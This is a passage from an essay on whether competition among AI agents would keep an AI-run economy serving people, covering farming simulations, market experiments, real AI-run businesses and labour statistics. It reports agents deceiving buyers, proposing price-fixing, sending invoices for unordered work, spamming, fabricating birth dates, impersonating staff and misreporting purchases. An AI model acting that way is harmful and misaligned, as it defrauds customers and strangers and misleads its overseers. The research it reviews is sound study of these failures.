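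Real AI systems could be selfish in both ways. An inspector can find an agent that has copied itself to another company's server, but a purchasing agent that slightly prefers suppliers using the same model is harder to detect, because each of its thousands of tilted decisions looks reasonable. The domestication argument is therefore much stronger for the first kind of behaviour. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) suggests that AI systems might also police one another, finding that agents that enforce norms pragmatically are more promising than merely altruistic ones.

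Human influence over AI depends as much on what people can withhold as on what they can see. In Ely and Szentes's model, people control all the electricity, but this doesn't help them because they cannot tell which machines deserve it. In Lo and Zhao's, people may judge perfectly and still lose their influence because AI no longer depends on them for repairs. In Pinter's, owners know their agents' goals exactly but cannot direct them. An owner who could see what an agent was doing, cut off its resources and replace its software would avoid all three problems. Boudry and Friederich have roughly this kind of owner in mind.

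They also rely on people making choices faster than selection can undo them, and the models mostly support this. In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, an AI population took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to the mixture that selection favoured, which is 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year. By contrast, a developer can replace an entire generation of systems in a few months. Blind selection among copies could matter soon only if AI systems began to redesign and deploy their successors without people choosing between them.

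Hendrycks's argument is harder to rebut when it is applied to the developers who choose which traits AI systems have. A dog breeder who insists on gentle dogs doesn't go bankrupt because a neighbour breeds fierce ones, but an AI developer who insisted on gentle systems might, if customers wanted systems that won contracts or battles and did not care how. Competition would then affect developers within a few years, long before it affected stray copies of their software.

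## Experiments on competition among AI agents and people

A selfish AI system that needs trading partners may fail if they all refuse to trade with it. Chassang tests whether such refusals could protect people, using a farming game in which a language model runs every farm. People in this game control nothing and receive only whatever beer the farms send them, whereas in Ely and Szentes's economy they control the electricity.

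### Farmers who can refuse to trade

Each run starts with 50 barley farms and 50 hops farms and lasts 100 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna makes the decisions for each farm by following its constitution, a list of up to ten principles in plain English. A round has five steps:

1. Each farm picks one of two seeds. Some seeds yield more than others, and one kind is rotten.
2. Each barley farm meets a random hops farm, and they read each other's constitutions. They can make beer only if both agree to trade.
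3. Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to people and invests the rest in expansion.
4. The farms revise their constitutions in light of what has just happened to them.
5. Forty farms die and new ones replace them. The more a farm has invested, the more new farms it is likely to win, and these inherit its constitution.

Chassang compares four starting constitutions. Altruists must send people at least half of their beer and avoid rotten seeds. Enforcers also refuse to trade with any farm that does not commit to sending people at least 40 percent. Recursive enforcers also refuse any partner that is not selective about its own partners.

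Pragmatic enforcers have the same rules but relax them when sharing becomes rare. They send people 50 percent if their partner has promised to share and 30 percent otherwise. If farms sent people less than 40 percent on average in the previous round, pragmatic enforcers trade with any farm that sends people something.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Beer produced | Successful trades |
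|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Sharing faded in all four groups. Altruists sent people about as much beer as they would have by sharing 50 percent for 28 rounds and then stopping. The equivalent figure was 43 rounds for enforcers, 53 for recursive enforcers and 66 for pragmatic enforcers. By rounds 80 to 100, farms in the first three groups sent people only about 6 percent of their beer. Pragmatic enforcers shared more than the other enforcers throughout.

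Simple altruism declines because a farm that gives away half its beer has only half as much to invest. Enforcement deprives selfish farms of partners, but a farm among enforcers loses nothing by dropping its enforcement rule, since its neighbours check only whether it shares. Once enough farms have dropped the rule, selfish farms can find partners again. Recursive enforcers prevent this by also refusing to partner with farms that have dropped the rule.

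Recursive enforcement works only while enforcers are a large majority of farms. Suppose enforcers give half their beer to people and trade only with each other, so selfish farms can trade only among themselves. If 80 percent of farms are enforcers, each finds a partner 80 percent of the time and invests an average of 0.4 units of beer, while a selfish farm invests 0.2. If 60 percent are enforcers, each invests 0.3 units and a selfish farm invests 0.4, so the selfish farms take over. The tipping point is 1/(2 − *s*), where *s* is the share of beer that enforcers give to people. When *s* is one half, enforcers must make up more than two-thirds of the farms.

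In the long run, random changes will sometimes push enforcers below that point, and it is much harder for them to recover than to collapse. Chassang proves that when such changes are very rare, the fraction of time in which every farm is an enforcer approaches

(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) / [1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)],

where *N* is the number of farms. With only ten farms and *s* at one half, this is 0.2 percent.

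Pragmatic enforcers avoid the trap. In the mathematical model, they share nothing and trade with everyone while they are a minority, so they grow as fast as selfish farms. They start sharing only when their majority is large enough for them to stay ahead. Under these conditions, all farms are pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. However, people receive nothing from them while they are a minority. The proof assumes that a selfish farm is as likely to turn into an enforcer as an enforcer is to turn selfish. Chassang considers this optimistic, since there are many ways to weaken a rule and few to rediscover it.

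Enforcement depends on farms being able to read each other's constitutions. Otherwise an enforcer could not tell whom to refuse, and its rules would protect people no better than simple altruism. The game also rules out lying, because the constitution a partner reads is the one that guides the farm. Chassang points out that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, but that outsiders may find it hard to check whether Claude applies it to every important decision. Farms could instead judge partners by their past behaviour, but that would not help if one company grew both hops and barley and needed no partners.

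The simulation is better evidence about which rules last longest than about how fast competition erodes them. In each round, the program has a 25 percent chance of overwriting one of a farm's ten possible principles, so a sharing rule has a 2.5 percent chance of disappearing. Over 100 rounds, overwriting alone would remove the original rule from about 92 percent of family lines, unless a later revision restored it. Chassang reports no version in which farms spread at random, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from competition.

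### What happens when buyers cannot check

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and paid them to solve arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with an altered version of a profitable agent's instructions. The study also included a comparison without this selection.

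In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In the other, they earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, but paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. A typical agent used about 300 tokens at the start, so it lost about 200 units a round. Agents that wrote out their working went bankrupt, and one late set of instructions began "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy fell to 10 percent.

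In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiments, agents became accurate in the market that punished mistakes and useless in the one that nobody checked. Rewriting cannot explain the collapse, because accuracy drifted upwards when the researchers replaced agents at random. The agents had not worked out how to exploit the market either, since nobody told them the payment rule or whether their answers were right.

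El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience that could not check their claims. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Each time, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini played 20 people choosing between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version the audience preferred and to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new texts for false or misleading claims.

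| Model and task | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | False or misleading texts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also rose in both models.

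The increases look larger in relative terms than in absolute ones. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 189 percent, which meant about three more such posts in every hundred. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods.

In 925 choices between sales texts, real people preferred the trained Llama model's version 56 percent of the time. The models had therefore learned something about persuading people as well as simulated audiences, though this test does not show that the false claims persuaded people. The audiences could not return the watch case, warn other buyers or sue, so the experiment shows what competition rewards when lying carries no penalty. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar drift toward deception across 50 scenarios in which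 competing agents revised their own strategies, even where honest strategies could still succeed.

Competing agents also make false claims without being trained to win. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival vending businesses in a simulation. The agents had instructions to make a profit but none about honesty. About 12.6 percent of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices, and such emails appeared in all 20 simulated years.

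Much of this may have been carelessness. About two-thirds of the offending emails contained false claims, and the agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for some of the offending emails, and these confirmed a bad intention in only 15 percent of cases, though summaries can leave intentions out. More capable models were neither more nor less honest. An agent was more likely to send an offending email if it had recently received one from the same rival, so one dishonest firm might make others less honest.

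### Whether AI sellers would keep prices high

Around a fifth of the offending emails proposed or hinted at coordinating prices. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a competitor that they both charge $3.00 for water.

Sellers can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term autonomous algorithmic collusion for prices that settle above the competitive level even though nobody designed the software to collude. A patient seller has a reason to keep prices high, because undercutting a rival today may start a price war that costs the seller more than it gained.

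In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents sell similar products over many rounds. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a long or short period.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
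| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

High prices were therefore harder to sustain when sellers differed or became numerous. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one had little effect on prices, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. The results for patience are a concern for an AI-run economy because capital there tends to flow to patient owners, and this selection could fill markets with the sellers most likely to keep prices high.

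How a company sets up its agents also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer, so theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary and revised their plans every 25 rounds drove prices down towards cost. When different kinds of agent competed, one sometimes held its price high while the other charged slightly less, and both prices stayed above cost. A regulator who read only the agents' instructions could miss these effects.

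An AI-run firm may have much lower costs than a human-run one but not pass all the savings on to customers. If automation cut the competitive price of a product from $10 to $5, two patient sellers pricing 22 percent above that would charge $6.10. Customers would save $3.90 instead of $5.

### When competition makes AI more helpful

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a person can sometimes do as well with several misaligned AI advisers as with one perfectly aligned adviser, because the advisers' biases cancel out.

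In the paper's example, a doctor consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each system's objective includes patients' recovery but also favours its own company's drug. Suppose there are two companies and the values are as follows.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 6 | 8 |
| Value to company A's AI | 10 | 4 |
| Value to company B's AI | 2 | 12 |

Company A's system places a higher value on drug A, the worse drug. But the two systems' values average 6 for drug A and 8 for drug B, which match each drug's benefit to the patient. If the doctor is about to choose drug A, company B's system gains by showing her the evidence for drug B.

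The same argument works with more advisers. If the doctor makes a worse decision than the evidence allows, a weighted average of the advisers' values is also lower than it could be. At least one adviser would then do better by telling her everything. In equilibrium no adviser can gain by changing what it tells her, so she must already be making the best decision.

The main condition is that the user's values lie close to some weighted average of the advisers' values, apart from a constant:

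*u* ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*.

Here *u* is the value of a decision to the user, each *U* is its value to one adviser, and none of the weights *w* is negative. Up to the constant, *u* lies in the convex hull of the advisers' values.

The simplest version of the result also requires that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to her best decision. A second version allows for a user who makes some mistakes. In a third, the user tests every adviser and then relies only on the best one, which gives developers a reason to build the adviser she will choose.

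To test whether the main condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its answers as the human's. They then produced 100 imperfect advisers by rewording the model's instructions. A weighted mix of the advisers matched the original answers substantially better than any single adviser did. Mixes of language models' answers also came closer to real people's answers in opinion polls.

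Averaging does not remove a bias that all the advisers share. If every drug company's system prefers drugs to exercise, every weighted average of them does too, and the doctor may never hear the case for exercise. AI companies may well share such a bias, for instance towards keeping customers talking. The advisers in the model also don't collude, but the pricing experiments suggest that a few patient ones might. Most importantly, the user in the model makes the final decision. In an economy where AI also chose and paid for the treatment, no adviser would need to convince the doctor.

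Competition improves the outcome in Collina and colleagues' study and worsens it in El and Zou's. Much of the difference arises because the user in the first study knows how each adviser behaves, while the audiences in the second know only what the models write.

### Competition and morals among people

Adam Smith argued that markets make people more civilised, and Marx expected them to bring out dishonesty. Experiments have not settled the question. In a study by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when deciding alone than when trading in a market, but later studies with other designs led to conflicting interpretations of the result.

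Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to design their own tests. They selected designs at random from 95 entries and ran 45 of them online with 18,123 people. Each design compared a competing group with a non-competing one.

In one experiment, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores. Those in the competing group could win a bonus by reporting more correct answers than a rival. In another, some participants competed at positioning sliders on a screen, and then everyone decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

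On average, competition worsened moral behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, the average competitor behaved about as well as someone at the 47th percentile of the comparison group. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.027 to 0.144, so the average effect was probably real, but small.

The results also varied more between designs than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve, their estimated spread implies that competition improves behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The 95 percent range for the effect in one randomly chosen design runs from a harm of 0.48 standard deviations to a benefit of 0.31. Huber and colleagues conclude that a single design provides little evidence on the general question, however many people take part.

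This is a reason to be cautious about the AI experiments too. Pragmatic enforcers again sent people the most beer when Chassang tried other models, but the game was the same. We would have a much better idea of how general the results are if several independent teams each tested competition among AI agents in their own way.

### From a contest to an economy

Competition among AI systems could have a large effect even though the effect on people was small. The participants competed for only a few minutes, and nobody made copies of the winners. Suppose that dishonest sellers win 53 percent of their contests with honest ones, and that after each round two copies of the winner replace the pair. Dishonest sellers would grow from 1 percent of the market to half in just under 80 rounds, without any individual becoming less honest.

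How quickly selfish farms take over depends heavily on numbers that the experimenter chooses. In Chassang's game, 40 percent of farms die each round, partly to keep the simulation cheap to run. If nobody enforced sharing or rewrote any rules, selfish farms would take about 15 rounds to grow from 1 percent to half of a population that shared half its beer. With a death rate of 4 percent, they would take more than 130 rounds. A round also has no fixed length in real time, so nobody can use the game to predict how many years an aligned AI economy would last.

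These experiments are more useful for comparing rules under the same conditions. Pilgrim and colleagues showed that agents with the same starting point could become accurate or useless depending on the payment rules. A similar test could let El and Zou's customers return goods that did not match their descriptions. If the models then became honest without losing sales, the main problem would be the missing consumer protection. If they learned to mislead customers in ways that never led to a return, the problem would be much harder to fix.

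## Businesses run by AI and what economic statistics show

The researchers in these experiments supplied the AI sellers with customers. Since 2025, several organisations have given AI agents real money and let them look for their own customers in ordinary markets. Most of these businesses have lost money, though the one with the longest record has improved a great deal.

### Fifteen businesses at a loss

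The most recent test is *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) from Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI runs businesses. In it, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours.

Each business in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, a website and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required the businesses to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

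| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it spent the least and so had the smallest losses. It put only $65 per business into advertising, and it applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An investor choosing by losses alone would have copied Astra and dropped the other two models, so profit over a few days is a poor guide to which business could grow.

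Fable found real demand, mostly for funeral programmes printed the same day and for reports that builders need for energy permits, but it struggled with the cost of reaching buyers. The funeral business took in $338 from two customers and spent about $840.

All 12 sales came through Google advertisements. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales instead of 11. If the extra customers had spent as much as the others and added no costs, Fable's revenue would have risen to about $1,640, against costs of about $1,710. Its five businesses would then have lost only about $14 each.

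Andon Labs did not run the same test with people. Many human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours, since they pay for advertising before they have regular customers. But the losses would be larger if they included the cost of running the models.

### Invoices for work nobody ordered

That cost can exceed everything else a small business spends. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven older models each had a computer, $300 and 72 hours, and were told to make as much money as they could. Together they spent about $360 on goods and services, while their computing cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent. If MMM-Bench's agents also cost $400 each to run, their computing cost $6,000 in total, more than twice their combined losses of $2,742.

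The seven agents earned nothing from customers. Their websites attracted 11 genuine visitors, and most of the agents spent most of their time in sleep mode. One, running Meta's Muse, stayed in that mode for over 40 hours without a break.

Others turned to spam. An agent running Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and offered to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Another agent, running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sold code audits. When email providers blocked its messages, it sent 50 invoices to strangers through the payment company Stripe, which it described in its written reasoning as "a legitimate sales action". The invoices totalled $12,350 for work that nobody had ordered and the agent had not done.

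Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices, so nobody knows whether anyone would have paid. A single payment of the average invoice, $247, would have made Qwen the best earner of the seven, much as deceptive sellers did well in laboratory markets where buyers could not check. MMM-Bench banned unsolicited messages, which ruled out this approach. The difference between the two tests may therefore be due as much to their rules as to the newer models.

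### A shop that stopped losing money

Only one of these experiments, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), has lasted long enough to show a change over time. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and Andon Labs supplied the equipment and stocked the shelves.

The first version, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money in ways a human shopkeeper could easily avoid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. Anthropic reports that when one of them questioned the discount, the agent announced that it would end the discounts but brought them back within days.

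By December 2025 the shop had expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss had become rare. The agent now used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, but Anthropic had also made many other changes, so the improvement does not show how much the models themselves had progressed. The agent could see what it had paid for each item and browse suppliers' websites, and its instructions told it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic counts these procedures among the most useful changes.

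Adding an AI manager helped less. The manager cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and made the same kinds of mistake. A firm that uses copies of one model to supervise each other may gain less from adding managers than a firm of people would.

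Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, now says he doesn't think "humans can do much better" at running the vending machine. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that AI agents have since managed a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden, hiring people for the physical work. Petersson has a commercial interest, since his company offers a platform for AI-run businesses, but he also says the agents do best in the simplest businesses.

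*Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS) describes how a café's AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in an oven, where they would probably have exploded. The manager also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account, reports that both the café and the shop were still losing money in September 2026. They pay high rents and staff wages, whereas an office fridge has few such costs.

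### Doing the work and running the firm

AI agents do far better when people tell them what to make. In 2026 they completed large software projects under the direction of engineers, who chose the goal and judged the result. Agents can also check software quickly by running tests. But to find out whether builders in Ohio will pay for a permit report, a business has to spend money on advertising, wait, and work out from a handful of sales whether the product, the price or the website was at fault.

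People run Anthropic, but by August its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson. Individual employees also produced more after they adopted new AI tools.

People's attention then became the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Some employees now build tools to track the agents instead. Hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise. This fits Jones and Tonetti's picture of production as a chain with weak links.

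The same bottleneck could turn a human-run firm into an AI-run one without anyone deciding that it should. If the agents' output doubled, employees would need the entire week to read it all. They would have to read a sample or have another agent read it for them, and a firm under pressure from faster rivals would find it hard to insist that they read more. Wilmers and colleagues studied their own employer, which makes the agents and hires people who are good at using them, so few other firms are likely to use agents as much.

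A firm also has to handle many tasks at once and deal with people who try to cheat it. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for attendees, and tried to trick it. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But Lichtenberg reports that as the requests piled up, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time.

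### Why a short test says little about next year

MMM-Bench tested the models of December 2026, and a small improvement in them could completely change its result. A business with costs of $100 and revenue of $96 shrinks every month until it closes, while one with revenue of $104 can reinvest and grow. An owner with an AI system that reliably earned $104 could start a thousand such businesses if there were enough customers. AI systems might therefore improve steadily for years while the businesses they run still lose money, and those businesses might then expand rapidly once they become profitable.

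Simulations give a better idea of the trend because researchers can repeat them with each new model. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra holds the record, with an average final balance of $15,515. The record has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month.

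Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulated year, according to Epoch AI. The best model makes a quarter of that. If the record keeps rising by $822 a month, it will take nearly five years to reach the human estimate, though progress may not be steady.

Finding customers is also much easier in the simulation than in the market, because simulated customers buy whenever the weather, season and price suit them, and the model never has to make them aware of its business. GPT-6 Astra leads the year-long simulation by a wide margin, yet its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales in MMM-Bench.

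Petersson guesses that AI could run a vending business now, a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. He thinks regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world will hold AI back more than a lack of intelligence. The eggs are evidence for the second point, but neither test comes close to the scale of a supermarket chain.

### Whether an AI can own or control a company

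An AI system that learned to run a profitable firm would still need a legal person to hold its bank account. AI systems cannot own anything under US law, but it is an open question whether software could control a company that has no human owner.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing US law might already allow software to control a company. A person would set up a limited liability company, a type of company whose members can write most of its internal rules, and become its only member. She would then adopt an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and resign. The company could go on owning property, signing contracts and going to court.

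The resignation is the weak point. Many states' laws dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, often 90 days, and lawyers disagree about whether an operating agreement can override this. Critics also expect judges to reject a reading of the law that no legislature intended. But the software could end up running the company without a resignation if the owner stopped paying attention.

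The proposals in Delaware and Argentina would replace this improvised arrangement with explicit rules. Under either proposal, an AI could make the daily decisions, but somebody would still have to fund the company or answer for its debts, which would give them a reason to watch it.

Andon Labs has shown that AI can control a business without owning it. An AI agent hired two people for the San Francisco shop, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The agents often lack the legal knowledge needed to run a business. Claudius and its AI manager nearly agreed to a contract on the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

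Rules written for people can also reward dishonest software. Websites often ask a new customer for a date of birth, which an AI agent does not have. In MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false one. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and it asked for human help 21 times. The AI manager of the Swedish café impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department. A system that lies can open accounts and get replies that an honest one cannot, unless the law gives the honest one a way to identify itself. Neon's false dates did not make it profitable, but they might have if the contest had been closer.

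### Signs of an economy turning away from people

Businesses like these are far too small to appear in national statistics. If AI-run firms became important, the effects might show up in the labour share, household consumption, investment and surveys of firms. All of these can also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

The US labour share is already at a record low of 53.0 percent, but offshoring, weaker unions and more powerful companies could all have contributed to the long decline. If the share fell by half a percentage point a year, it would take almost a century to reach 5 percent. A fall of several points in a single year would be much stronger evidence than the record low that machines were replacing people.

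An AI boom could also hide the change for a while. Official figures count bonuses and exercised share options as pay, so if an engineer makes $5 million from exercising share options, a hundred office workers earning $50,000 each could lose their jobs without changing the labour share. Statisticians also have to estimate how much of self-employed people's income is pay for work and how much is profit.

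The gap between productivity growth and pay growth also needs careful interpretation, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts pay for consumer prices and output for the prices of what businesses produce. If rents and grocery prices rise faster than machinery prices, pay will appear to lag behind productivity even when workers' share of income is stable.

Household consumption is a more direct measure of whether an economy serves people. It has long been about two-thirds of US output. In Binder's automated economy, people would reinvest more than half of net output, so their consumption would make up a much smaller share. They would not necessarily be poorer. If output doubled from 100 to 200 while the household share fell from 68 to 45 percent, household consumption would still rise from 68 to 90.

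Total consumption doesn't measure how consumption is divided among households. In the same example, the richest tenth of households might have consumed 15 at the start and 50 at the end. Everyone else's consumption would then have fallen by about a quarter, from 53 to 40, in an economy that looked twice as prosperous. To detect this, a government would have to track what poorer households buy, especially food and housing, where machines might compete with these households for land.

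AI investment is harder to measure, because national accounts have no category for it. Economists usually add up spending on computers, software and data centres, some of which has nothing to do with AI. They also have to subtract imports. A data centre that costs $100 million and contains $60 million of foreign chips adds only $40 million to domestic output during construction.

A small part of the economy can also account for a large share of growth. If an economy grows from 100 to 102 while AI investment rises from 1 to 2, AI investment accounts for half the growth but only about 2 percent of output. If it stayed at 2 the next year, it would add nothing to growth, even though just as much was being built. Investment figures also do not distinguish a data centre that serves households from one that serves only other machines, because the accounts do not follow the chain of orders to its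 end.

Similarly, surveys that ask firms whether they use AI don't distinguish a bakery that drafts its emails with a chatbot from a company whose software chooses the products, sets the prices and hires the staff. The proportion of firms that use AI could reach 100 percent while people still made every important decision, or stay low while a few large AI-run firms took over whole industries.

The hours that Wilmers and colleagues counted at Anthropic are better evidence of how much work agents do, but they still don't show who makes the decisions. A better survey would ask how much a firm's software may spend without approval, how often a person overrules it, and whether the firm could keep operating for a week if its owners switched the software off.

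## Historical cases of growth that bypassed people

Statistics on AI cover only a few years, which is too short to show growth bypassing people. Historians have much longer records of growth that left particular groups behind, but in every case people still owned the assets and made the decisions.

### British workers in the Industrial Revolution

Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46 percent, while real wages, meaning what wages could buy, rose by only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent, closing most of the gap. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the lag after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described the misery of English workers.

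Allen traces the lag to a shortage of capital. New machines and fast-growing cities required more factories, houses and railways than Britain had, so the profit rate rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent. Workers saved almost nothing, while landlords saved about 14 percent of their income and capitalists about 20 percent. Investment could therefore rise only if more income went to owners. Owners saved about 6.8 percent of output when land and capital each earned 20 percent of national income, and about 9.4 percent once capital earned 40 percent and land 10 percent.

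By the middle of the century Britain had enough capital for the new methods, and further investment raised wages. This depended on machines being poor substitutes for workers, since a new mill was useless without people to run it. Population growth also contributed to the lag in wages, which almost disappears when Allen removes population growth from his model. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages kept up with output. In an AI-run economy, new capital would include the workers needed to run it, so wages might never catch up.

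Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer estimates of output and prices to dispute how far wages lagged.

| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per worker | 46% | 38% |
| Growth in real wages | 12% | 21% |
| Labour share | 55% to 49% | 57% to 59% |

Crafts cites two other estimates of real wage growth, 35 and 46.5 percent, which would leave little or no lag, but he sees no good reason to prefer them. He thinks workers gained little mainly because there were few gains to share. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth before 1830.

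In Crafts's figures, wages lagged behind output even though the labour share rose slightly. The gap came from prices, as it can in today's US statistics. British products became cheaper relative to the things workers bought. If a mill's workers double their output and the price of cloth halves, the mill takes in no more money than before. It can pay the same share in wages, but those wages buy no more bread.

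Workers' pay can rise while labour's share of income falls, as it recently has in the United States. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in the US labour share accounted for 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that the share is still above the level that would maximise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. Below that level, more automation would lower wages. If the share fell from 60 to 5 percent, output per worker would have to grow twelvefold to keep the average wage unchanged.

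### The hand weavers

National averages don't show what happened to workers replaced by machines. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people still did by hand at home, and many former spinners took it up. The first wave of automation made weavers scarce and well paid.

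The hand weavers' good fortune lasted about 20 years. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that a hand weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers continued to earn about 120. In real terms, the weavers lost more than half their income. Many stayed in the trade because there were few other jobs nearby, and some because they hated factory discipline.

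The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame, can't explain all of the early fall. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 hand weavers, 30 percent more weavers than in 1806. The early power looms were hardly faster than hand looms. Weaving was easy to learn, so too many weavers probably caused much of the fall at first. The power loom then made a recovery impossible. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast as a hand loom, and by 1850 only 43,000 hand weavers were left.

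Acemoglu and Johnson think British wages eventually rose because railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, and because workers gained votes and trade unions. The vote probably came too late to start the rise, since real wages began to climb around 1840 and Parliament did not extend the vote to large numbers of working men until 1867. New work and the extra capital in Allen's account fit the timing better, and both raised wages by making employers compete for labour.

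The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he had changed his mind by 1821. In a letter that year, he wrote that if machines could do all the work, nobody would want to hire people.

### Soviet investment

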